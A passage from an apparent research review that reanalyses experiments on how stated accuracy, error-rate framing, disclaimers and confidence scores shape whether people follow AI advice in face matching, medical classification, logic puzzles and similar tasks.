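| Unknown | 75 | 2.48 | −0.38 |

A lower c means people accept advice more readily, so they accepted it most readily under the 95% label. They were also slightly less sensitive under that label, but the regression supports the change in readiness more strongly than the change in sensitivity.

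If a label makes people better at judging advice, it raises the odds of a correct decision whether the advice is correct or incorrect. If it only makes them more sceptical, it lowers those odds when the advice is correct and raises them when it is incorrect. Multiplying the two effects therefore gives the change in sensitivity, and dividing them gives the change in readiness to follow the advice. For the 70% label, the ratio is 1.44 ÷ 0.83 = 1.74, which is the significant interaction. The product is 1.20, which is far from significant by a rough calculation from the published standard errors (p ≈ 0.4). For the unknown label, the product is 1.48, which is closer to significance but still not significant (p ≈ 0.09).

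The 95% label therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept advice, but there is no firm evidence that it changed how well they judged that advice. The criterion was almost the same for the 70% and unknown labels. This fits the speed-dating results, where a 70% figure also had much the same effect as no figure.

Only the differences in sensitivity (d′) between labels are informative about how well people judge advice. A high d′ alone is weak evidence of good judgment, because a participant who ignored Facenet and looked only at the faces would also have agreed with it mostly when it was right, giving a high d′.

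Kokje and colleagues also used signal detection analysis to examine how participants judged the faces, rather than how they judged the advice. Sensitivity measured how well participants told matching pairs from mismatched ones, and the criterion measured how readily they answered "match". They report higher sensitivity when the advice was correct, which is almost bound to happen if people follow it. Participants also leaned more towards answering "match" when the advice was incorrect.

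### No figure did as well as 95%

Over all decisions, participants' performance did not differ significantly between the labels. In the regression, a typical participant's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94.1% with the unknown label, 94.0% with the 95% label, 93.3% with the 70% label and 92.2% without advice. Kokje and colleagues say in their abstract that advice improved performance most when they gave no accuracy figure, but the lead over the 95% label was tiny.

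Advice significantly improved participants' performance when the system was labelled 95% accurate or its accuracy wasn't given, but not when it was labelled 70% accurate (p = 0.056). Performance with the 70% label didn't differ significantly from performance in the other two conditions, so these results don't show that the label did harm.

The group average stayed below Facenet's accuracy even under the unknown label. (The percentages for a typical case are higher than the group averages, which a few very hard pairs pull down.) Forty people did better than Facenet under the unknown label, 31 under the 70% label and 30 under the 95% label. But 30 people also did better without any advice, and in a block of 48 pairs, one or two decisions can determine whether someone scores above Facenet.

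Kokje and colleagues conclude that revealing an AI's accuracy has no advantage. Their data support this when the stated figure is close to the truth, since the 95% label worked no better than no label. But the setting may have left little room for a benefit, because participants matched faces well without help and had no money at stake.

The design could also have exaggerated the labels' effect, because every participant saw all of them. Someone who has just finished a block labelled 95% may take more notice of a 70% label than someone who sees only the 70% label.

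### True and false labels on real and generated faces

Boyd and colleagues had also tested false labels, in their experiment on telling real faces from computer-generated ones. The advice came either from a detector with about 60% accuracy or from a set of invented verdicts, 90% of them correct, which participants believed came from an AI. Each participant judged 18 faces alone and then 18 more with the AI's verdicts. In the labelled groups, which had 50 people each, a sentence above each face gave the AI's accuracy as 60% or 90%. This figure was true for half of these groups and false for the others.

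| AI's accuracy | Label | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | None | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

With the weaker AI, people told it was 90% accurate agreed with it 3.9 points more often than people told it was 60% accurate (margin of error about 6 points). With the stronger AI, the difference was 3.0 points (margin of error about 4.5 points). Neither difference is statistically significant. Averaging the two gives a stronger test, but the result still falls just short of significance (p ≈ 0.07).

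Boyd and colleagues reported a benefit from knowing the AI's accuracy, but it appears only with the stronger AI, where people given the true label scored two points higher than people given no label. With the weaker AI, they scored about one point lower. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The two equations used for the hotel reviews also give the shares of correct and incorrect advice that people followed here. The weaker AI is the better test because it was wrong on about seven of the 18 faces, compared with about two for the stronger AI. When the label changed from 60% to 90%, people followed more of the weaker AI's correct verdicts (67%, up from 63%) and more of its incorrect ones (48%, up from 45%). Sensitivity hardly changed (0.45 and 0.48), while the criterion moved from −0.10 to −0.20. As with Facenet, the higher label apparently made people more willing to accept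 both correct and incorrect advice.

People agreed with the 90% accurate AI 3.0 points more often. If they had chosen at random which extra verdicts to follow, this would have raised their accuracy by 2.4 points, and it actually rose by 2.8. Agreement with the 60% accurate AI rose by 3.9 points, which would have added only 0.8 points to accuracy if they had chosen at random, and the actual gain was 1.3.

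People agreed with the 90% accurate AI about six or seven percentage points more often than with the 60% accurate one, even when both had the same label. Boyd and colleagues take this as a sign that people can recognise a better AI for themselves, but only two or three of those points could reflect such recognition. People were right about 56% of the time on their own, so even someone who ignored the AI's answers would have agreed with the better AI about four points more often.

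### Noticing a weak system without a label

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) provides better evidence that people can judge a system from its advice. Participants judged whether the faces in 84 pairs matched, without help. For another 84 pairs, some of them saw verdicts from a simulated system that was either 93% or 55% accurate. In one experiment they knew the system's exact accuracy. In another they knew only that it would be right on "most" trials. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy between the two halves, in percentage points.

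| | Knew the exact accuracy | Knew only "most" |
|---|---|---|
| 93% accurate system | +7.4 | +7.0 |
| 55% accurate system | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| No advice | −1.1 | −1.2 |

Before collecting the data, Carragher and Hancock predicted that people would gain more from the better system if they knew its accuracy, and that the weaker system would make people less accurate if they didn't know it. Neither happened, and knowing the accuracy had no significant effect. But this compares two separate experiments with about 50 people per group, and the difference between the gains from the better system with and without knowing its accuracy has a margin of error of more than three points.

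Participants were right about 76% of the time on their own. The formula for uniform switching predicts that switching in 30% of disagreements with the weaker, 55% accurate system would lower their accuracy by about six points, but people who didn't know how accurate the system was lost only one. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people notice a system's errors when they can easily see the right answer themselves.

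People also didn't defer to a system truthfully described as highly accurate. In another of their experiments, participants knew the system was 97.6% accurate, but they got only 83% of decisions right with its help, up from 75% alone. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) also describes people's use of such advice as highly inefficient.

People can check a verdict about two faces by looking at them. Participants given the game-show transcripts had no such check, and they didn't notice when the AI was weak. A stated accuracy may matter more when the advice is hard to verify. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) reports that people were less able to tell whether the system's suggestions were accurate when the face-matching task was harder. Kokje and colleagues used photographs taken minutes apart, but a passport photograph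 may be ten years old, so border officers might depend on an accuracy label more than the students in that study did.

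## Stating errors instead of accuracy

An AI that is right 80% of the time is wrong 20% of the time, so a developer can truthfully state either number. People often respond differently to two descriptions of the same fact, an effect psychologists call attribute framing. In a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a 50% success rate than when told it had a 50% failure rate.

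Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether stating an automated adviser's error rate instead of its accuracy changes how people use its advice. In an experiment by Lacson and colleagues (2005), cited in Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people used an automated aid to spot a letter among other letters. They used it differently depending on whether the researchers described it as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) compared the same two percentages for an AI adviser in a desert-survival exercise and found no difference. People accepted less of the AI's advice when given either figure than when given none, whereas in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, any figure made people follow the advice more.

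Rejection rates give discrimination just as well as following rates do. If people reject a share R_w of wrong advice and a share R_c of right advice, then:

Discrimination = (1 − R_c) − (1 − R_w) = R_w − R_c

A warning therefore improves discrimination only if rejection of wrong advice rises by more than rejection of right advice. Better decisions may require more than that, because most AIs give more right advice than wrong. In a task with two possible answers and an AI of accuracy a:

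Change in final accuracy = (1 − a) × change in R_w − a × change in R_c

When an AI is 80% accurate, rejecting one more percentage point of its right advice cancels the benefit of rejecting four more points of its wrong advice. This is how the 70% label in the face-matching experiment could widen the gap and still slightly lower a typical participant's accuracy.

### "80% correct" and "20% wrong"

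In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute asked 175 university students to imagine they were clinicians testing for an invented disease. The students looked at pictures of tissue samples and classified each as positive or negative, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation displayed above each one. The AI was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

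The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One group (64 people) read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another (52) read that 80% were correct, and the third (59) read nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to 20%.

As in the face-matching experiment, participants didn't answer before seeing the advice. The table therefore counts an error as following incorrect advice if the AI also got that sample wrong, and as rejecting correct advice if the AI got it right.

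| | No figure | "80% correct" | "20% wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 71% | 80% | 87% |
| Right advice rejected, samples with 60% dark cells | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| Right advice rejected, all samples | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Errors in 60 samples | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The samples with 60% dark cells give the fairest comparison, because their colours were as evenly mixed as those in the samples the AI got wrong. Participants who read the "20% wrong" message rejected wrong advice 16 points more often than those given no figure, and rejected right advice on these samples two points more often. Vicente and Matute found no difference between the groups on the samples where the AI was right. The message therefore passes the test for discrimination, and participants who read it also made fewer errors overall.

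In their abstract, Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error reduced the following of incorrect advice more than emphasising accuracy did. The averages differ in that direction, but the evidence for a difference between the two wordings is weak. The seven-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points. The researchers split the ten incorrect recommendations into two blocks of five. The only significant comparison in either block was in the second, where the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group given no figure (p = 0.022). In that block, the "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from the "20% wrong" group (p = 0.997) or from the group given no figure.

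The error wording may not work by making the AI seem less accurate. At the end, the "20% wrong" group estimated that the AI had been wrong 27% of the time, while the "80% correct" group estimated 35%. Estimates in the "80% correct" group varied widely, perhaps because some people entered the share of correct recommendations by mistake. The group with no figure came closest to the truth, at 22%, yet followed the most wrong advice. They knew roughly how often the AI failed, but this did not help them distrust it on the right samples, even though all its errors were on the same kind of sample.

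The task was easy, which also limits what the improvement means. In the researchers' earlier work, people without help made errors on at most 6% of such samples. An AI that was wrong on 17% was little use to them, so a warning could improve their results just by making them ignore the AI and look at the cells. When people can't find the answer themselves, the same caution would probably also make them reject more of the AI's correct advice.

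### A warning without a number

Vicente and Matute's second experiment replaced the percentage with a general warning. All 198 participants, from an online panel, read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half also read that such systems are not infallible and can be biased or make wrong recommendations. The task was the same, except that the AI was now wrong on the samples with 60% dark cells.

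The third experiment repeated this with 243 new people and added a group that also read the warning but classified every sample without the AI. The table gives the share of errors in both experiments. The "AI right" row covers only the samples with 40% dark cells, which were again the most comparable.

| | Second: no warning | Second: warning | Third: no warning | Third: warning | Third: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
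| Samples the AI got wrong | 30% | 17% | 35% | 32% | 4% |
| Comparable samples, AI right | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Same samples as the first row, after the AI was off | 28% | 14% | 24% | 15% | 6% |

In the second experiment, people who saw the warning followed wrong advice less often, by about 12 points, and rejected right advice no more often. In the third, the reduction was only three points, which was not significant, and rejection of right advice rose by two. Averaging the two reductions, weighted by their precision, gives about nine points, with a margin of error of about seven. A general warning probably helps a little on this task, but the reduction won't always be as large as 12 points. Vicente and Matute also cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which people read about an AI's limitations and still followed its incorrect advice.

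In the third experiment, people with the AI made about twice as many errors as people without it, even after a warning. Over the 60 samples, the average participant made about 1.9 errors with no AI, 3.9 with the AI and no warning, and 3.8 with the AI and a warning. On the comparable samples that the AI got right, it saved people about one mistake in ten, but on the ten that it got wrong, it added about three.

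### Errors that outlast the AI

The last row of the table comes from a second phase, in which everyone classified 25 more samples without the AI. People who had worked with the AI kept making some of its errors, which Vicente and Matute call acquiring its bias. In the second experiment, participants who had read the general warning did this less, and their error rate on these samples was about half that of the others.

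The third experiment is weaker evidence for this. Compared with people who had never used the AI, participants who had used it without a warning made significantly more of these errors, while those who had read the warning did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning reduced the acquired bias. But testing this requires comparing the two groups that had used the AI, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The difference was nine points, with a margin of error of about nine, so the result is borderline. Since the second experiment found an effect in the same direction, the warning probably gives some protection.

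The protection did not extend to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, participants who had read the warning classified 59% of these samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 66% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, neither percentage wording had a significant effect on how participants classified such samples.

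### How much weight people give a percentage

Rewording an accuracy figure might also matter because people misjudge percentages. *Human Misunderstanding of Stated AI Accuracy*, a study with samples of 91 and 20 people, found that people undervalued high figures and overvalued low ones. That would fit some earlier results, such as hotel-review participants following an AI more after reading that it was only 50% accurate. But a low figure still has an effect, as Bhattacharya and colleagues found when they told people that a lie detector was 20% accurate.

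Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain choices under risk, describes the same pattern in gambling. People choose as if they had replaced each probability p with a weight, w(p). In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed this formula:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Smaller values raise the weight of small probabilities and lower the weight of large ones. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 from people's choices between possible gains. With this value, an 80% chance counts as 61% and a 20% chance as 26%.

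Applied to an AI, this predicts that people should follow its advice more when they read its error rate than when they read its accuracy. "80% correct" would count as 61%, but "20% wrong" would count as 26%, which seems to leave 74% for correct. Vicente and Matute expected people to follow the AI less when they read its error rate, and their averages went in that direction. Another part of prospect theory could explain this. People give losses more weight than gains of the same size, and a stated error rate draws attention to what they might lose. The weights are also not beliefs about probability, since the two in this example add up to 87% rather than 100%.

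Weighting alone also doesn't explain why people follow accurate AIs too little. A loan officer who is right 70% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the officer discounts both figures by the same curve, the AI's figure still gets the higher weight, because weight always rises with probability at this value of γ. The officer would wrongly overrule the AI only if they discounted its stated accuracy more heavily than their own.

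Careless or uncertain answers are a simpler possible explanation for the same pattern. Someone who reads that an AI is 95% accurate can overvalue it by at most five points but can undervalue it by far more, and the reverse is true for a very low figure. Such answers would therefore pull the average towards the middle even if nobody weighted probabilities as the theory describes.

A sample of 20 is too small to distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 14 of 20 people undervalued a high figure. The share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, a range that includes an even split. If 64 of 91 people did so, which is about the same share, the range would be roughly 60% to 80%, but that would still establish only the direction of the error. Estimating the shape of a weighting curve takes accurate measurements at many percentages, and with 20 people each measurement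 would be very imprecise.

### Three changes to a language model's advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate ways of making people think before they follow advice. They recruited 400 people from an online panel and analysed data from 397. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers selected the advice so that about half was good and half was bad, and paid a small bonus for correct answers.

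One group saw the plain advice. In the disclaimer group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information, since the model might not know the full context. In the highlighting group, red and pink shading marked words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out.

The jar task needs a definition of reliance, because people can move part of the way towards a suggested number. Bo and colleagues measured this as the weight of advice:

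Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 300, sees advice of 500 and settles on 420 has a weight of advice of 0.6. In the table, a weight above 0.5 counts as reliance. Like RAIR and RSR, the table leaves out cases where the first answer already matched the advice (or, for the jars, came close to it). "Change" is how many points discrimination rose or fell compared with plain advice.

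| | Logic: over-reliance | Logic: under-reliance | Logic: change | Jars: over-reliance | Jars: under-reliance | Jars: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | – | 61% | 20% | – |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | +17 | 53% | 26% | +2 |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | +4 | 58% | 20% | +3 |
| No final answer | 37% | 42% | +11 | 45% | 55% | −19 |

(Over-reliance has a slightly wider meaning here than in the hotel-review experiment. On the logic questions, it includes switching from one wrong answer to another.)

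On the logic questions, highlighting significantly increased rejection of wrong advice, by 18 percentage points, but also increased rejection of correct advice by 14. It therefore mostly made people follow the model less, which would be harmful with a more accurate model. If the AI were right in 80 of 100 disagreements, the same changes would make people miss about 11 more useful corrections and avoid fewer than four more harmful switches.

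Leaving out the final answer did better on the logic questions, where it raised rejection of wrong advice by 19 points and rejection of right advice by eight. On the jars, it raised them by 16 and 35 points. Participants had to do the last calculation themselves to learn what the model recommended, and Bo and colleagues suggest that many decided it wasn't worth the effort. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.17 for the increase in under-reliance, which is hard to reconcile with a change of 35 points. When the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, the increase was smaller but clearly significant.)

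Only the disclaimer reduced both kinds of error, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues report that it was the only intervention that improved appropriate reliance, based on the ratio of helpful to unhelpful advice followed, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). They had decided in advance not to correct for the number of tests. Correcting for just the three interventions would raise the p-value to 0.12. The 17-point gain in discrimination has a margin of error of about 20 points, by a rough calculation from the number of participants.

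The ratio can also rise when people become more reluctant to follow both helpful and unhelpful advice. If the share of helpful advice followed falls from 60% to 40% and the share of unhelpful advice followed falls from 40% to 20%, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, but the gap stays at 20 points. Something similar happened with the jars when the researchers counted people as relying on the advice only if they adopted it almost completely. With the disclaimer, the share of unhelpful advice followed fell by 11 points, a significant drop, and the share of helpful advice followed fell by eight points. The ratio rose from 1.45 to 1.91, but the gap grew by only three points.

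None of the three changes significantly improved final performance. Across all groups, participants got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with advice. They would have got 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. On those questions, people's confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had chosen well. In the disclaimer group, people who took the advice gained less confidence when it was bad than when it was good, but this difference was not significant in the other groups.

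### Repeated disclaimers

Participants in these experiments saw the warnings only briefly. Vicente and Matute showed theirs at the start of a task that took about 14 minutes, and Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer four times. People who use a chatbot every day may see the same sentence hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that users could learn to ignore it, as people ignore alarms that are usually false. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers on financial and medical information, raises the same concern about standard wording that appears under many kinds of answer.

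A warning that people do notice can also put them off a good system. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues (2024), in which people trusted a fair model less when it came with an explicit warning about bias. They recommend matching warnings to the model's actual performance. Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely, but the developer would need to know when that is.

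## Information about the particular case

Developers can measure an AI's accuracy separately for different types of case, and many systems also estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, this information varies from case to case, so it could help people choose which advice to follow.

### Accuracy by type of case

An overall accuracy figure is an average across types of case, weighted by how common each type is. If wₖ is the share of cases that are of type k, and aₖ is the AI's accuracy on them, then:

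a = Σ wₖaₖ

Suppose the 80% accurate loan AI is correct for 90% of salaried applicants, who make up three quarters of the total, and for 50% of self-employed applicants. A loan officer who is right 70% of the time on both groups, and knows only the AI's overall accuracy, does best by always following the AI, which gives 80 correct decisions in 100. If the same officer knows the AI's accuracy for each group, they can follow it for salaried applicants and ignore it for the self-employed, which gives 85. The overall figure also depends on who applies. If three quarters of the applicants were self-employed, the same AI would be only 60% accurate.

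Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this kind of disclosure in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Their 225 participants detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds, and some read short descriptions of how the AI performed on particular groups of cases. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, these descriptions could improve people's accuracy both by helping them spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate.

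People can use an AI's accuracy on each type of case only if they can tell which type they have. A loan officer can see that an applicant is self-employed, but a doctor who hears that an AI recognises 60% of influenza cases doesn't know whether the patient has influenza. The doctor needs to know how often the AI is right when it gives a particular diagnosis, which depends on how common the disease is.

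Von Felten and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and about 1% of the women screened have cancer. Among 1,000 women, the test flags eight of the ten who have cancer and 99 of the 990 who don't. It classifies 899 women correctly, so its overall accuracy is about 90%, but only about 7% of the women it flags have cancer. A test that cleared everyone would be 99% accurate but would find no cancers. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when performance on the rare class is poor.

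An AI can also do badly on a class because that class was rare in its training data, a problem called class imbalance. Von Felten and colleagues built two models that diagnosed the common cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten symptoms. They trained one on equal numbers of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. The unbalanced model was 95.0% accurate on its training data but only 73.2% accurate on the test data. The balanced model scored about 82% on both. Always answering "dengue" would have scored about 90% on the unbalanced training data, so the 95% was little evidence of how well the model recognised the other two diseases.

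Even 73% could overstate the model's accuracy in Europe, where almost every patient with these symptoms has a cold or influenza. The paper doesn't give the accuracy for each disease, but if dengue, colds and influenza were equally common in the test data and the model recognised nearly all the dengue, it was right on only about 60% of the colds and influenza. Its overall accuracy in Europe would then also be about 60%.

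The researchers asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose 60 invented patients with each model, answering before and after they saw its advice. Half of each model's advice was correct, and participants received no accuracy figures.

| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 55% | 12% |
| RSR | 58% | 75% |
| Discrimination (points) | 13 | −13 |

With the unbalanced model, participants accepted hardly any useful corrections. Von Felten and colleagues think participants noticed the model's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. But participants had also read that dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases, and it was far more common among the patients they saw. Rejecting a dengue diagnosis was sensible given what they had read, and it would have lowered RAIR whether or not they had noticed the model's bias.

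The unbalanced model's advice still made participants more likely to choose dengue. Their first answers also shifted towards dengue over time, much as Vicente and Matute's participants picked up their AI's errors. The experiment compared two models, so it can't show whether telling people about the imbalance would have helped. But participants could not have worked out which diagnoses to doubt from a truthful statement that the model was 73% accurate.

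### What calibration adds, and what it doesn't

A confidence score is finer than accuracy by type, because it is the AI's estimated probability that its answer to one particular case is correct. Scores are calibrated if they match the facts, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A common measure of how far they miss is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar scores and average the gap between score and accuracy:

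ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers.

To help people decide which answers to trust, an AI's confidence scores must be well calibrated and also differ between correct and incorrect answers. An AI that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give people only its overall accuracy.

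Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on one half of 100 cases and 65% accurate on the other half. The user is right 70% of the time on each half, believes the AI's accuracy scores, and follows its advice when the score is above 70%.

| Scores shown on the two halves | ECE (points) | When the user follows the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 0 | Always | 80 |
| 95% / 65% | 0 | First half only | 82.5 |
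| 99% / 85% | 12 | Always | 80 |
| 65% / 95% | 30 | Second half only | 67.5 |

The scores in the first two rows are equally well calibrated, but only those in the second row help the user exceed the AI's overall accuracy. In the third row, the AI is overconfident on the hard half, so the user can't tell when to step in. In the last row, the scores mislead the user about when to rely on the AI, and the user does worse than they would alone.

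Even the best scores add only 2.5 correct decisions here, because the user is only slightly more accurate than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure. If the user were right on only 60% of those cases, they would do best to follow the AI every time, and the scores would add nothing.

In an early experiment, described in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict incomes with an AI's help. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were more likely to trust the AI's recommendations when its confidence score was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%. People used the scores as intended, but Zhang and colleagues concluded that this was not enough to improve decisions, which also depended on whether people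 knew things that could make up for the AI's errors.

### Confidence beside an accuracy figure

People seem to respond less to confidence scores when they also see an accuracy figure. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, everyone saw both. The yes-or-no predictions were the same for all participants, but the confidence scores were between 0.5 and 0.8 for some and between 0.8 and 1 for others.

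High scores made people believe the predictions more. Among those whose model was right on 55% of the first twenty dates, high scores raised belief that a prediction was correct by an average of 7.2 percentage points. The effect on switching was much smaller (0.15 standard deviations) and could have been due to chance. After people had seen how the model performed, higher scores still raised belief but had no detectable effect on how often people followed the predictions. Stated and observed accuracy did have a detectable effect on how often people followed them.

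Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They suspect that people anchored on the score when rating their belief, because both used a scale from 0 to 1. If so, the rise in belief may be a poor measure of what people really thought. They also suggest that people switch only when their belief passes some threshold, and that a rise of a few points often isn't enough.

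Ignoring the scores may also have been reasonable after the feedback screen. Some participants had seen scores above 0.8 on every date and then learned that the model was right about only 55% of them. Others had seen scores below 0.8 from a model that turned out to be 95% accurate. Anyone who compared the scores with the model's accuracy would have concluded that the scores were unreliable.

The experiment doesn't contradict the income study, because it made a different comparison. Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw high scores throughout with people who saw low scores throughout. They didn't test whether the same person followed a model's more confident predictions more often than its less confident ones, and they didn't score correct and incorrect advice separately. The scores were also a weak guide to correctness for many participants, since the correlation was clear in only one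 of the four models (r = 0.64) and between 0.18 and 0.28 in the other three.

### High, medium and low confidence on logic puzzles

Fregosi and colleagues scored reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately. Their 184 participants each solved 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers. For each puzzle, they chose an answer and rated their confidence in it from one to four. They then saw the AI's answer, with its confidence described in words as high, moderate or slight. They could change their answer and confidence rating, and they rated how useful the advice was.

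The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the 20 puzzles, whereas people in a pilot got about 26% right without help. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and confidence labels. The researchers called a puzzle calibrated if right advice was labelled highly confident or wrong advice was labelled only slightly confident, and miscalibrated if those labels were swapped. Eight puzzles were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, and the other five had medium confidence.

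After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by two on the miscalibrated ones. Fregosi and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated confidence scores significantly improve decisions.

The 20 points are the difference between participants' unaided first answers and their final answers. No group saw the advice without a confidence label, so the gain includes whatever the advice alone would have achieved and doesn't measure the benefit of showing calibrated scores. The advice alone could achieve a lot when the AI is about twice as accurate as the user. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the average gain was about 12 points. By the formula for uniform switching, a person who is right 26% of the time and switches in half of all disagreements with a 50% accurate AI also gains 12 points, with no labels and no ability to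 tell good advice from bad.

In this experiment, "calibrated" also describes single answers, though calibration is normally a property of many answers together. A perfectly calibrated AI will still be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence, but each of those errors would count as miscalibrated here.

Participants worked with a single AI, rather than with a calibrated one and a miscalibrated one. Its confidence labels were right on eight of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance. The researchers then divided the puzzles by whether the label happened to be right. Anyone who tends to follow high-confidence advice and ignore low-confidence advice will do well where the label was right and badly where it was wrong. The 18-point gap between the two sets is therefore good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but it doesn't show how much they would gain from labels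 that were usually right.

The two sets also contained different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty. Fregosi and colleagues don't report how many puzzles in each set came with correct advice, and a set with more correct advice would show a larger gain regardless of the labels. They acknowledge that the fixed order and the choice of puzzles may have affected the results.

Their reliance results are more informative. They report the number of useful corrections that participants refused for each one they accepted (conservatism bias), and the number of right answers they gave up for each one they kept (automation bias). Converting these ratios gives approximate values for RAIR and RSR. (The printed formulas are ambiguous, but this reading comes close to reproducing the reported gains in accuracy.)

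| AI's stated confidence | RAIR | RSR | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 68% | 34 |
| Medium | 41% | 93% | 34 |
| Low | 14% | 88% | 2 |

(The last column comes from unrounded values.)

Participants accepted 65% of useful corrections when the AI sounded sure and 14% when it sounded unsure. When the advice was wrong, they gave up 32% of their right answers if the AI sounded sure and 12% if it sounded unsure. High confidence therefore made people follow both correct and incorrect advice more often, as a high overall accuracy figure does. But a confidence label can vary from case to case, so the same response could help if the labels were usually right.

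The label was the same for every piece of advice in a row, so it can't explain the discrimination of 34 points within the high and medium rows. Participants must have used something else, such as confidence in their own first answer or a second look at the puzzle. When the advice was labeled low confidence, they hardly switched, so they had little chance to benefit from checking.

Fregosi and colleagues also give a combined score for appropriate reliance, which was 47% on the calibrated puzzles and 25% on the miscalibrated ones. The score includes cases in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start, but only if the participant's confidence then moved in the right direction, so it is hard to compare with scores from other experiments.

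Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful on the calibrated puzzles (2.21 out of 4, against 2.09), although nobody had told them which puzzles those were. The researchers suggest that people sensed when the AI's confidence didn't fit its answer. A simpler possibility is that some answers look right once pointed out. The AI's confidence made a bigger difference to the ratings, with high-confidence advice scoring 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87.

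If people rely too little on a good AI, exaggerating its confidence might help. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which this sometimes improved people's decisions. That result fits the formula for uniform switching, as long as the AI is more accurate than its users. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggeration could be dangerous when the stakes are high, and their own results support the objection. People gave up far more right answers when the AI was confidently wrong, and exaggeration would make confident errors more common.

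### Probabilities for every answer

An AI can also give a probability for each possible answer, which shows people the main alternatives. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes a test of this with 100 science and engineering students. They solved ten visual reasoning puzzles, each with eight possible answers, and earned money for each puzzle they got right. The researchers divided them into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI, and the others saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a language model's explanation, a heatmap of the image, or a probability for each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles.

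| | With explanation | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Recovery from wrong advice | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Correct answers | 57% | 60.5% |

In this study, a recovery means that a participant rejects the AI's wrong answer and finds the right one. The group with probabilities recovered more than twice as often as the group with explanations, but followed correct advice less often. In 100 decisions, it would have gained about 8.5 correct answers from the extra recoveries and lost five by rejecting correct advice, a net gain of about 3.5.

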